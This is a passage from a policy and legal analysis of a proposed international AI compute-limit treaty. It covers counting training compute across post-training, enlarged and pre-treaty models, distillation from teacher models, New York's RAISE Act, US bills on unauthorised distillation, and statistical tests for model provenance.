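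Suppose several companies train a model further in turn, each adding 30% of the total computation used to make the version before. No addition reaches a third of the previous total, but the total grows by a factor of 1.3 each time. After nine additions it is 1.3^9, or about 10.6, times the original. If additions are instead measured against the original model, the first is 30% and the second is 39%, so the second exceeds the one-third limit. SALT II avoided the same problem with missiles by setting its baseline as of a fixed date.

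Under a fixed baseline, once a model has used up its allowance, even a small update to repair a safety fault would be illegal. A treaty could make an exception for such updates. Article IV of the MIRI draft already lets the Coalition Technical Body authorise carve-outs for activities it considers safe, such as safety evaluations and medical technology.

A percentage limit also gives developers a reason to overstate the compute used to train the original model. If a model took 4 × 10^24 FLOP and its developer claims 6 × 10^24, a one-third allowance for further training rises from 1.3 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^24 FLOP. A cap on cumulative compute would give developers a reason to understate the same figure, so a treaty that used both rules could catch some false figures by requiring one number for both.

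The MIRI draft's fixed limit stops the allowance from growing with the model, but permitted additions can still add up. Ten post-training runs of 9 × 10^22 FLOP would double the training compute of a model that started at 9 × 10^23 FLOP, to 1.8 × 10^24. Reaching 10.6 times the original amount would take about 96 such runs, compared with nine under the percentage rule.

Each of the ten runs is above 10^22 FLOP, so inspectors would have to approve it and could refuse. But without a rule on totals, they might approve the runs one by one, since each would look much like the last. A tribunal looking for a common plan would find none if the developer had chosen each run only after seeing the results of the previous one.

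For models trained entirely under the treaty, the simplest solution is to apply the main limit to all the training in a model's line of descent. The developer in this example could then add a total of 10^23 FLOP over any number of runs. Nobody would have to decide whether a stage was pre-training or post-training, and a developer that wanted to use half its computation on reinforcement learning could train a smaller base model.

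### Enlarged models

Enlarging a model makes the MIRI draft's definitions harder to apply, because some of the parameters are old and some are new. Suppose a developer trains a small model with 5 × 10^23 FLOP, enlarges it and trains the result with another 8 × 10^23. The developer would say that the second run is pre-training of a new AI and is below the limit of 10^24. An accuser would say that it is post-training of the small model and is eight times the post-training limit. Both readings are plausible. Adding up all the training in a model's line of descent avoids the dispute, because the total is 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP under either reading.

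Pistillo and Villalobos would go further and lower the threshold for enlarged models, because enlarging an existing model takes less computation than training the larger one from scratch. They cite experiments in which it saved between 20% and 76% of the computation. For a threshold of 10^26 operations, they suggest lowering it to 5 × 10^25, or 2 × 10^25 to be cautious.

Lowering the threshold for a model built from a smaller one may count the same saving twice if the smaller model's training is already included in the total. In one experiment, researchers saved about 45% by starting from a model half as big. Suppose the large model would take 10^24 FLOP to train from scratch. If the small model learned from the same amount of data, its training took about half of that, 5 × 10^23 FLOP. Training the enlarged model then takes 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP, so the total is 1.05 × 10^24 FLOP and the saving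 disappears. A lower threshold would therefore penalise the developer for computation that has already been counted.

Another experiment saved about half of the computation even though training the small model took only 1% of the total. A cumulative count would not include that saving. The saving is a real gain in efficiency, like a better algorithm, and a treaty that adjusted its threshold for every such gain would need constant revision. The MIRI draft's list of approved techniques seems a better way to handle it.

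### Models older than the treaty

If a treaty counted all the computation used to train a model and its predecessors, even an hour of fine-tuning would be illegal for models already above the limit when the treaty took effect. The MIRI draft excludes computation from before the treaty, but it limits each new run separately. So forty-five approved runs of 9 × 10^22 FLOP each would together double the 4 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-R1.

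A ban on training a model past a certain total applies to the new training, even if lawful past training counts toward the total. A state accused over such a model might argue that this is retroactive, because under Article 28 of the Vienna Convention a treaty doesn't normally bind a state in relation to acts that took place before it entered into force. But the past training only affects how much more training is allowed. Similarly, a city that bans buildings above ten storeys can stop an owner from adding an eleventh floor to an old building without penalizing the owner for the existing ten.

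The International Law Commission takes a similar approach to breaches made up of several acts. According to its commentary on Article 15, the series begins with the first act after the obligation took effect, though a court may still consider earlier acts as background or as evidence of intent. A tribunal could therefore look at the old computation, but the breach would date from the new training. Ordering a state to delete the original model as well would be hard to justify.

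Retroactivity is therefore a weaker objection to counting the old training than the practical ones. Nobody knows exactly how much computation went into training many older models, and a total ban on adapting them would stop a great deal of harmless work. A treaty could instead count only the training done after it takes effect, with a single allowance for each existing model. With an allowance of 10^23 FLOP, R1 could receive 2.5% more training, whether in one run or fifty.

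The MIRI draft is oddly strict about small models from before the treaty. Suppose a developer trained a model with 2 × 10^23 FLOP before the treaty and wants to add 5 × 10^23 FLOP of continued pretraining. The total of 7 × 10^23 would be below the main limit of 10^24, but the draft treats any further training of an older model as post-training, which has a limit of 10^23. The addition would be five times that limit, yet the developer could lawfully train a new model from scratch with more computation. It would make more sense to apply the main limit to an older model if all its training, old and new, stays below that limit.

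Some models will be halfway through pre-training on the day the treaty takes effect. A developer might have used 6 × 10^23 FLOP by then and plan to use 6 × 10^23 more. If the unfinished checkpoint is "an AI created before this Agreement", the remaining training counts as post-training and uses six times the limit. If it isn't, the tribunal has to decide whether the run includes the training done before the treaty took effect. Negotiators could avoid this with a transitional rule. The European Union gave providers of models already on its market in August 2025 two years to comply, and the Commission doesn't require them to retrain a model where that is impossible.

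### Testing for changed behaviour

Computation is only a proxy for how much a model has changed, so another approach is to measure the change itself. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, propose this in an external study for the Joint Research Centre. They would test the original and the modified model, score both on four broad cognitive abilities, and add up the differences:

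d = |a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + |a₃ − b₃| + |a₄ − b₄|

Here a₁ to a₄ are the original model's scores, and b₁ to b₄ are the modified model's. If d exceeds a chosen cut-off, the regulator could treat the modified model as a new one.

Suppose a model scores 3.0, 2.5, 4.0 and 3.5, and an update raises the first score to 3.2 and the third to 4.1. The distance, which is the sum of the changes, is 0.3. A later update takes the scores to 3.5, 2.6, 4.3 and 3.5, which is 0.6 from the previous version and 0.9 from the original. The two distances add up exactly because no score rose and then fell. With a cut-off of 0.8, neither update would create a new model by itself, but together they would. A regulator would still have to compare the latest version with a fixed baseline, the original model, just as it would under a test based on a percentage of computation.

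Pacchiardi and colleagues also consider comparing the two models' answers to individual questions. They prefer comparing broad abilities because two models can answer differently without one being more capable, and because that comparison depends less on which questions are chosen. They set no cut-off, which they regard as a policy decision.

A test based on changes in a model's behaviour would cover a small amount of very effective training that a computation limit misses, and would exempt a long training run that changed almost nothing. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that some fine-tuning methods use much less computation than others, so the same number of FLOP can have different effects. They want experiments to establish how well computation predicts changes in behaviour before a regulator relies on it.

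However, inspectors can run the test only after at least some of the training, a drawback for a ban that led MIRI to limit computation instead. Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no way to guarantee in advance how far a given amount of fine-tuning can change a model, and they doubt one will appear soon. The developer also controls the model and could train it to do badly on the tests.

The formula would need changing too, because it counts losses of ability as well as gains. A developer that removed a model's ability to design pathogens might create a "new model" under this test, although the treaty should encourage that change. Counting only gains would fix this, but a weak model may still be harmless after a large gain.

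Changed behaviour is a poor definition of a prohibited run because of these problems, but it can still be a useful reason to stop one. Under Article IV of the MIRI draft, the Technical Body can ask for checkpoints during any run above 10^22 FLOP. It could test them against the model's fixed baseline and pause the training if the model's abilities had risen too far, even if most of the computation allowance remained. The developer would be in breach only if it kept training after being told to pause.

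## When should a distilled model carry its teacher's computation?

A distilled model usually starts from random weights and learns from its teacher's outputs, so adding up the training in its line of descent would leave out the teacher's training.

### How a student learns from a teacher

In ordinary training, the model gives a probability to every possible next token and then learns which token actually came next. If the text reads "She poured the tea into a cup", only "cup" is right. A teacher model can supply a richer target. It might give "cup" a probability of 60%, "mug" 30% and "glass" 10%, and training then pushes the student towards all three figures. The two methods try to minimise different quantities:

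Ordinary training: −log q(actual token)

Distillation: −Σ p(token) × log q(token)

q is the student's probability, p is the teacher's, and the sum covers every token in the vocabulary. Suppose the student gives the three words 50%, 25% and 25%. With natural logarithms, the first quantity is 0.69, and it keeps falling until the student gives "cup" all its probability. The second is 0.97 and reaches its minimum, 0.90, when the student's probabilities match the teacher's.

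A developer usually needs the teacher's parameters or its owner's help to get these probabilities. A developer with neither can train the student on text that the teacher writes, as it would on ordinary data. This text carries less information per token than the probabilities do, but any customer can collect it. In a third method, on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer and the teacher grades each token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that this gives the student more detailed feedback than reinforcement learning, which may give only one score for the whole answer.

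All three methods require somebody to run the teacher, which takes about two operations per parameter for each token. With a large teacher and a lot of data, running the teacher can take more computation than training the student.

### How much computation a teacher saves

The most systematic evidence on pre-training comes from *Distillation Scaling Laws* by Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025). They trained teachers and students with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters, on up to 512 billion tokens. They found that with limited training, a student learns more from a teacher than from plain text, but the advantage shrinks as training continues, so distillation doesn't save a fixed amount of computation. Given enough data or computation, distillation can't beat ordinary training. Larger students can train for longer before the advantage disappears.

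The saving also depends on whether the teacher already exists or will train many students. Distillation can be efficient in either case, but if a developer has to train a teacher to make only one student, Busbridge and colleagues recommend ordinary training instead.

Better teachers don't always produce better students. Beyond a certain point, a stronger teacher is too hard for the student to imitate, and the student ends up worse than it would have been with a weaker one. Researchers call this the capacity gap. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) also found that a weaker teacher can help a stronger student. The computation used to train a teacher is therefore a poor guide to how much the student gained from that teacher.

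The savings in post-training look larger. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, a survey, gives figures for Qwen3, a family of Chinese models. On-policy distillation took 1,800 GPU-hours (hours of work by one chip) and produced a score of 74.4% on a mathematics competition, while reinforcement learning took 17,920 GPU-hours, about ten times as many, and produced 67.6%. The survey also repeats a claim that distillation can reduce computation by a factor of 50 to 100. *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO* (2026) traces that claim to a 2025 blog post that gives no separate GPU-hours or running times for the two methods, so the tenfold figure has better support.

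Even a tenfold saving could bring training within the MIRI draft's post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP. A developer who needed 8 × 10^23 FLOP of reinforcement learning would exceed the limit, but could stay within it if distillation achieved the same result with 8 × 10^22 FLOP.

### One student, three totals

Suppose a teacher model has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens. Its student has 8 billion parameters and trains on 5 trillion tokens, and the teacher labels each token with its output probabilities.

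| Work | Calculation | FLOP | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (5 × 10^12) | 2.4 × 10^23 | 2.4 × 10^23 |
| Labelling by the teacher | 2 × (7 × 10^10) × (5 × 10^12) | 7 × 10^23 | 9.4 × 10^23 |
| Training the teacher | 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^12) | 8.4 × 10^23 | 1.78 × 10^24 |

Under a ban at 10^24 FLOP, the student is at 24% of the limit if a rule counts only its own training, 94% if the rule adds the labelling, and 178% if it adds the teacher's training as well.

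There is a good case for counting the labelling, as Erben and colleagues recommend when a teacher supplies its probabilities. The developer did the labelling for this student, and it took nearly three times as much computation as the student's own training. But the total depends on the teacher's size. With an 80-billion-parameter teacher, the labelling would take 8 × 10^23 FLOP and bring the total to 1.04 × 10^24, which is over the limit, although the student might be no better.

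The case for adding the teacher's training compute to the student's, as Aguirre would, is weaker here. Training the teacher took 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, so the teacher is lawful. Distillation mostly passes on abilities that the teacher already has. Some students in the experiments by Busbridge and colleagues did outperform their teachers, but it would be surprising if this student matched a model trained from scratch with 1.78 × 10^24 FLOP. The student may not even need the teacher, since it trains on about ten times as much data as any model in those experiments and could be past the point where distillation helps.

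The argument changes if training the teacher took 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The student might then come close to abilities that the ban was meant to prevent, although its own training would still be at 24% of the limit. Adding the teacher's computation to the student's gives a sensible answer here, but it is unnecessary because the teacher exceeds the limit by itself. A treaty could base the student's status on that fact alone.

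### Cover the student or lower the threshold

Pistillo and Villalobos make two proposals. Under one, the law would cover every distilled model whose teacher exceeded the threshold, however small the student. This would include students of an "incognito" teacher, their term for a large model that a developer trains but never releases.

They also propose lowering the threshold for distilled models in proportion to the computation that distillation saves. They estimate that distillation cuts computation by a factor of up to about ten. At a factor of ten, a threshold of 10^26 operations would become 10^25, and the MIRI draft's main limit would fall from 10^24 to 10^23.

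The tenfold figure rests partly on comparisons of size. TinyBERT, for example, is 7.5 times smaller than the language model it learned from. But training computation doesn't always fall in proportion to size. The 8-billion-parameter student above has about a ninth of its teacher's parameters, yet its training took 29% as much computation. Pistillo and Villalobos also plot distilled and ordinary models of equal performance, and the best distilled models in that plot needed 60% less computation, a 2.5-fold reduction.

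Their highest figure, a fiftyfold saving for the MiniMA model, comes from *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023). In its pilot experiments, the researchers made each student by removing some of the teacher's parameters (pruning), then distilled the teacher into what was left. A pruned student belongs to its teacher's line of descent, so a count of that line already includes the teacher's training and needs no special threshold.

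The newer evidence suggests that a factor of ten is plausible for post-training but often too high for pre-training, where the saving can disappear. A fixed factor also applies to students of lawful teachers. The table shows how four rules would treat a student whose own training took 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP, excluding labelling.

| Teacher's training | Count the student only | Add the teacher | Cover students of over-limit teachers | Lower the limit tenfold |
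|---|---|---|---|---|
| No teacher | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP | Allowed | Banned | Allowed | Banned |
| 4 × 10^24 FLOP | Allowed | Banned | Banned | Banned |

Only the rule about over-limit teachers treats the two teachers differently. But it would miss a student that learned from several lawful teachers, such as one trained mainly on code and another on biology. That student might be able to do more than any of its teachers, and the case resembles one in which a developer joins separately trained models with a router. If the developer had planned this from the start, a tribunal could reasonably consider the combined computation. With a single lawful teacher, neither model is over the limit, and combining them probably doesn't produce a model that is.

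### Prohibited teachers and old ones

If the teacher's training broke the treaty, the breach was complete before the student existed. If the same state was responsible for both models, a tribunal could treat the student as a product of the breach and order the state to delete both. If the tribunal ordered only the teacher's deletion, the state could comply and still keep much of the teacher's capability in the student.

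If the student is trained in a different state from the teacher, the student's state has probably not broken the MIRI draft. Article IV limits the size of training runs but doesn't forbid training on an unlawful model's outputs. A treaty would need a separate prohibition on that, whatever the size of the student's training run. The prohibition should probably apply only to people who knew or should have known where the outputs came from.

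A teacher trained before the treaty is harder to deal with because its training broke no rules. The MIRI draft limits each post-training run of DeepSeek-R1, for example, to 10^23 FLOP, but a developer could use R1's outputs to pre-train a new model with 9 × 10^23 FLOP, and then post-train that model further. The student's run would also be lawful, but the developer would have avoided the restriction on building further on old models.

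The simplest remedy would be to apply the post-training limit to students of older models that exceed the main limit. The student with 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP would then be illegal. This would be harsh on a developer who only wants a smaller, cheaper version of an existing model. Such a student may have no new abilities, but it could run on fewer chips, which would make it harder for inspectors to find. The Coalition Technical Body, which has the power to authorise safe activities, could permit some of these students after testing them.

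### What New York wrote and then removed

New York's legislature tried to put a distillation rule into law. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million. It also included any model produced "by applying knowledge distillation to a frontier model" if the computing cost exceeded $5 million. An earlier version of the bill had no minimum cost for distilled models.

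The Act's $5 million minimum spared small developers, but it was fairly high. At MIRI's estimate of about $1 million for 10^24 FLOP, $5 million would pay for about 5 × 10^24 FLOP. The Act also counted only the cost of the "final training run", which leaves out the teacher's training. The student in the example would cost around $240,000, so it would fall outside the Act even if its teacher were one of the largest models in the world.

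The Act defined knowledge distillation as "any supervised learning technique" in which a larger model, or its output, trains a smaller one with similar or equivalent capabilities. This definition is too narrow. A developer could argue that on-policy distillation is closer to reinforcement learning than to supervised learning. A student that learned only to write code does not have capabilities similar to a general-purpose teacher's. The teacher also need not be larger. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a method that uses models of 4 billion parameters to guide the training of a stronger one. A treaty would do better to define distillation as the use of one model's outputs to train another, regardless of their relative sizes.

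Governor Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after agreeing changes with the legislature, and the amendment became law on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amendment removed both the distillation clause and the minimum cost of $100 million. The amended law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, counts the original training run and later modifications of a preceding model, in the same words as California's law (New York State Senate, 2026). A distilled model with new parameters will therefore count as a frontier model only if its own training is large enough, unless a court interprets "modifications" to include distillation.

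### Chains of students

New York's first version had another gap. It counted a distilled model only if the teacher was a frontier model in its own right, with more than 10^26 operations. The definition excluded a second model distilled from the first, because the first qualified only through distillation.

A treaty that added only the immediate teacher's computation would have the same problem. Suppose a teacher trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP is used to train Student A, which takes 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP. Student A then labels 5 trillion tokens for Student B, which is the same size and takes the same computation to train. The labelling takes only 8 × 10^22 FLOP because A is small. Adding A's training, the labelling and B's own training gives B a total of 5.6 × 10^23 FLOP, which is below the limit of 10^24, although B's abilities may come largely from the original teacher.

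Adding up the computation of every generation would bring B under the ban, but it would also ban long chains of lawful models. It is better to pass on the teacher's legal status without its computation. If A comes under the ban because its teacher was over the limit, A should count as an over-limit teacher when it trains B. A chain that starts from a lawful teacher would have no over-limit status to pass on.

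A treaty could count the teacher's computation toward a student only if the student made some minimum use of the teacher's outputs. It could also stop counting that computation for a line of students once tests showed that they had become much weaker than the original teacher. Since the developer wants the restriction lifted, it should have to request those tests and provide the records.

### A stranger's model behind a public service

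In the cases so far, the developer could know how much computation its teacher took. A developer that pays to use another company's model through a public service sees only the model's answers. The company may not have published how much computation it used for training, and the customer cannot measure it. A rule that added the teacher's computation to the customer's total could therefore make the customer's compliance depend on a number it cannot obtain.

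It would be fairer to require each service to declare whether its model exceeded the limit. A developer who then trained a model on many of the service's answers could not claim not to have known. The service's owner would normally have done nothing wrong, and might be trying to stop such training.

This is close to what American companies have accused Chinese laboratories of doing. According to Defense One (2026), Anthropic said in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. The same month, OpenAI told a congressional committee that it had seen signs that DeepSeek was still trying to distil American models.

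A limit on training computation would hardly restrict this. If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens, the total would be 32 billion tokens. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on all of them would take about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which is barely above the MIRI draft's reporting level and 13% of its post-training limit. If the three companies had split the exchanges equally, each could have trained a model of that size on its share without reaching the reporting level.

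In an April memorandum, the White House accused entities based mainly in China of copying American models on an industrial scale (PBS News, *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models*, 2026). The day before, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would create a public list of offenders and authorise sanctions (Just Security, *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*). The vote was 43 to 0 (The Lobby, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, 2026). The bill had not become law by mid-November. In October, members of both parties proposed another bill to develop federal guidance for dealing with such campaigns (Johnson, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, 2026).

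The U.S. House version of the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) shows one way to define unauthorised distillation. It covers the "unauthorized extracting" of a closed model's capabilities to train or improve another model. The person querying the model must also have evaded access controls, used false credentials or broken terms that forbid such training. Officials could infer the purpose from evidence such as the number of questions, their focus on particular abilities and coordinated accounts. Training that the owner has authorised is exempt.

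Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, supports the bill but considers this definition too broad. Terms of service are private contracts that differ between companies and change often, so they are a poor basis for federal sanctions. She would require both account fraud and a systematic effort to extract a model's abilities. She also wants the government to publish a summary of its evidence against each company on the list, because much of that evidence would probably come from the accusing companies.

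Supporters of the bill link distillation directly to limits on computing power. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, argues that distillation lets China get around American controls on chip exports. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee concluded in November that much of China's apparent progress depends on abilities taken from American models. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the campaign as a new round of technology controls, driven by American unease about China's open models.

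People also disagree about whether governments can enforce such rules. *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) concedes that stopping distillation entirely may be impossible, since a banned company can open new accounts, but argues that sanctions would still deter some of it. Companies can also make distillation harder themselves. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes how Anthropic stopped users from editing earlier parts of a conversation, a technique that had helped them extract the model's reasoning. Neither sanctions nor such restrictions need to stop all copying to be useful, since training a capable student this way usually takes a great many answers.

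A treaty could borrow the bill's list of suspicious circumstances, but the bill's definition serves a different purpose. The bill protects an owner's property, so distilling a model with the owner's permission is lawful. Permission should make no difference under a treaty meant to prevent dangerous models. A company that distils its own over-limit model creates the same danger as a stranger who distils it through false accounts, and a model distilled from a weak one is harmless even if its developer broke the terms of service.

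The dispute would make a distillation clause difficult to negotiate. If American companies kept their older models while the treaty stopped others from distilling those models, China could see the clause as a way to preserve an American lead. A rule that applied equally to companies' use of their own older models would be easier to defend.

### Counting the teacher more than once

If a rule adds the teacher's 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP to each student's total, twenty students' totals will count the same computation twenty times. This would be an error if the treaty were meant to limit the total computation that chips perform. It makes more sense if each total is a proxy for that model's abilities, since the twentieth student learns as much from the teacher as the first.

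Dividing the teacher's computation among its students would let a developer bring existing students under the limit by training more of them, although it looks fairer. With ten students like the one in the example, each would carry 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP of the teacher's training, and its total, including labelling, would be 1.024 × 10^24 FLOP, just over the limit. If the developer trained ten more, each student's total would fall to 9.82 × 10^23 FLOP, and the first ten would become lawful.

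Drafters could also count the same advantage twice by combining rules, as with enlarged models. If a treaty both lowered the limit to 10^23 FLOP and added the teacher's training, the student in the example would be almost eighteen times over the limit. A rule that depends only on whether the teacher exceeded the limit avoids both problems, because it adds no computation to the student's total.

### Using the list of approved techniques

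A rule about which teachers developers may use could go in the MIRI draft's existing list of approved techniques for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. The Coalition Technical Body could approve distillation from teachers below the main limit but refuse it from teachers above that limit or from those teachers' students. Inspectors would apply the rule before training began, and a developer who used a forbidden teacher would break the treaty no matter how little computation the student needed.

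The list could also distinguish between methods. The Technical Body might allow a developer to train a new model on a small set of answers from an older one, for example to teach it to refuse dangerous requests, but forbid using the older model to label trillions of tokens. The Technical Body could revise these conditions as researchers learned more about when distillation saves computation, which would be much easier than renegotiating a numerical factor in the treaty.

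But the list doesn't apply to training below 10^22 FLOP. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on all 16 million exchanges that Anthropic complained about would take roughly 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP, assuming 2,000 tokens per exchange. To cover distillation on that scale, negotiators would have to restrict access to the teacher or make an exception to the right to train small models without oversight.

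## How could a tribunal tell that two models or runs are linked?

Rules on lineage and distillation work only if somebody can prove where a model came from. The developer of model B usually has the records, but it may deny any connection with model A, and its government may back the denial. Investigators then have to find out from the models themselves whether B started from A's parameters or learned from A's outputs. Researchers have built tests for both, mostly to help companies catch people who copy their models.

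### Comparing parameters

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for investigators who have both models' parameters. It relies on the fact that every new model's parameters start as random numbers. Each layer of a model contains thousands of small units, each with its own row of parameters. If models A and B started from different random numbers, there is no reason for unit 1 of A to resemble unit 1 of B. But if B started from A's parameters, its unit 1 is an altered copy of A's.

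The test pairs the units in a layer of model A with those in the same layer of model B so that the partners are as similar as possible, then checks whether partners have the same position. In a layer of five units, two unrelated models would match in perfect order once in 120 times. With thousands of units, this practically never happens by chance. The test converts the closeness of the match into a p-value, which is the probability of a match at least that close if the models were unrelated, and combines the p-values from all the layers.

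Zhu and colleagues tried this on 21 public models with the same architecture, and the test identified all 69 related pairs among the 210 possible pairs. One of the models descended from Llama 2 but had trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third as many as Llama 2 was trained on, and the test still clearly matched it to Llama 2.

A developer could defeat this version by rearranging the parameters. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a more robust version, which compares two parts of each layer that have to stay aligned for the model to work. It gives no exact p-value, but it separated the related pairs from the 141 unrelated ones, and it still worked after they retrained single layers from scratch. It can also trace individual layers, which would help with models that a developer has pruned or assembled from several others.

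A match doesn't show which model came first, or that either came from the other. If two rival companies fine-tune the same original model, their models match even though neither company used the other's work. The test also doesn't link a distilled student model to its teacher, because the student starts from its own random weights.

### Testing a model from outside

An accusing state may have only a customer's access to B. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test for this situation. The test sends the same random prompts to both models and counts how often their next tokens match. It then makes the same comparison between B and control models, which do similar work but are known not to be B's ancestors.

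Suppose B agrees with A on 600 of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control model on 450. The gap is almost seven times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. If B agreed with A on only 470, the gap would be less than one standard error and the test would find no link.

Nikolić and colleagues ran their test on more than 600 models. It found 80% to 90% of the links that existed, and 90% to 95% of the links it reported were real. But heavy further training makes a derived model behave less like the original, so the test is most likely to miss large continued pretraining, which is the most important kind to catch under a treaty.

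*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the order of A's training data instead. A model remembers the examples it saw late in training a little better than the early ones. The investigator measures the probability B assigns to each of A's training examples and checks whether it rises with the example's place in A's order. If B is unrelated to A, it shouldn't, even if both models trained on the same texts, because developers normally shuffle their data into a random order. In tests on over 40 fine-tuned models, the p-value was at most about 10^-8 in all but six cases.

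The method can work on text that B generated, without any access to B. If the investigator repeats the last part of A's training with the data reshuffled, a few hundred tokens can be enough. Otherwise, the test needs several hundred thousand. A positive result shows that B isn't independent of A's training. In principle, a model distilled from A could also give a positive result, so the test may not distinguish descent from distillation.

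### Detecting a teacher

Chen and Du (2026), in *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*, test whether a suspect model was distilled from a given teacher model. They train two groups of "shadow models", one on the teacher's written reasoning and the other only on reference answers. They then measure how well the suspect and the shadow models predict the teacher's reasoning, and see which group the suspect's score resembles. With one teacher of 7 billion parameters and suspects of 3 billion, the test caught every distilled model at a significance level of 0.02, which means it should wrongly flag about 2% of independent models.

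Other methods look for the training data. *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that a distilled model produces more tokens with near certainty when it answers questions from its distillation data. This can reveal which questions were used, but not which teacher answered them. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) mentions watermarks, which are hidden signals that a teacher's owner puts into the teacher's outputs and later looks for in suspected students. Watermarks can't help with outputs that the owner released unmarked.

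The tests need different kinds of access:

| Test | Link | Needed from A | Needed from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Descent | Parameters | Parameters |
| Nikolić and colleagues | Descent | Answers to prompts | Answers to prompts |
| Kuditipudi and colleagues, with queries | Descent | Training data in order | Token probabilities, or estimates of them |
| Kuditipudi and colleagues, text only | Descent | Training data in order, and a late checkpoint for the stronger version | Text |
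| Chen and Du | Distillation | Written reasoning | A measure of how well B predicts that reasoning |

Inspectors under the MIRI draft could ask for most of this for runs above 10^22 FLOP, though the treaty should also require developers to keep a record of the order of their training data. A foreign government without inspectors' access would mostly have to rely on query-based tests, which are easier to evade. Nikolić and colleagues assume that B's developer doesn't know how their test works. *Stemma* (2026) describes a newer test that needs only text from B, but it assumes that nobody has adapted B to evade the test, which a developer accused of breaking a treaty might well have done.

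### Why unrelated models can look related

Models that learned from the same data tend to behave alike. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that independently trained models can resemble each other more than a model resembles its own descendant. Zhu and colleagues found that the outputs of Code Llama, a descendant of Llama 2, differed more from Llama 2's than those of two unrelated models did. Tests that compare behaviour therefore depend on well-chosen controls. If A and B are both medical models and all the controls are general chatbots, ordinary medical knowledge could look like copying.

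Public text causes a different problem for distillation tests. A model trained on web pages that include AI-generated text may learn to imitate a teacher its developer never used. Chen and Du's independent shadow models learned only from reference answers, so a model trained on thousands of the teacher's answers found online might score higher than they did, even if its developer hadn't distilled the teacher on purpose. Investigators could reduce this risk by training some of the shadow models on public text from the same period. Even then, it could be hard to tell whether a suspect model learned from the teacher itself or from another student of the same teacher.

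### Screening ten thousand models

A test that is rarely wrong can still produce mostly false accusations if investigators use it on enough models. Suppose inspectors screen 10,000 models, 20 of which learned from a prohibited teacher. A test with Chen and Du's error rates would flag all 20, along with 2% of the other 9,980, or about 200 models. Only about 9% of the 220 flagged models would have learned from that teacher.

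The inspectors could give those 220 models a second test with the same error rates. If the two tests' errors are independent, about four wrongly flagged models remain alongside the 20 students, and 83% of the remaining flags are correct. But models that were wrongly flagged because they had trained on the teacher's public text would probably be flagged again for the same reason.

The test is much more convincing against a model that investigators already suspected for other reasons. Suppose account records already make distillation as likely as not. Among 100 such suspects, the test would flag all 50 students and one innocent model, so 98% of the flags would be correct. A tribunal should therefore ask how the accuser came to test this model and how many others it tested first.

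Nikolić and colleagues' figures also depend on the mix of models. In their larger benchmark, 383 of the 531 models were derived from others. If only a few models in a thousand came from A, a much smaller share of the reported links would be real.

Parameter tests work far better when inspectors have to compare many models. Ten thousand models form about 50 million pairs, so a test with a 2% error rate could produce a million false matches. If inspectors accepted a parameter test as a match only when its p-value was below 10^-8, they would expect about 0.5 false matches across all those pairs.

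### What the tests can't show

Even a perfect test of descent doesn't measure how much computation was used to train B after it branched from A. Zhu and colleagues' test gave the same result, a p-value too small for the computer to store, for an ordinary fine-tune of Llama 2 and for the model trained on 750 billion extra tokens. Training on those tokens took about 3 × 10^22 FLOP by the usual formula, enough to need approval under the MIRI draft. The tests also can't show whether anybody planned A and B together, which matters most for models that a developer trained separately and then combined.

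A tribunal would need other evidence for these points:

- **Computation:** job logs, chip and electricity records, and the monitoring data that cloud companies keep.
- **Which model came first:** dated checkpoints, with digital fingerprints that the developer lodged with inspectors at the time.
- **Distillation:** stored copies of the teacher's answers, payments to its owner and records of the accounts that queried it.
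- **A common plan:** budgets, design documents, internal messages and the applications that the developer sent to inspectors.

Engineers could testify about which checkpoint they loaded, what they expected to do next, and why the work stopped and restarted. The reason for the interruption is more relevant to what they had planned than to whether they wanted to evade the limit.

The International Court of Justice would probably trust documents from before the dispute more than test results from after it. Tomka, then the Court's president, said in *Speech by H.E. Judge Peter Tomka* (2014) that the Court prefers evidence given at the time of the events by people with direct knowledge. It is cautious about material that a party prepared specially for the case, which would include an accuser's own test of B. The Court can appoint independent experts, so it would do better to have them repeat the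 test. It can also ask a state for documents and formally note a refusal.

### How certain do judges have to be?

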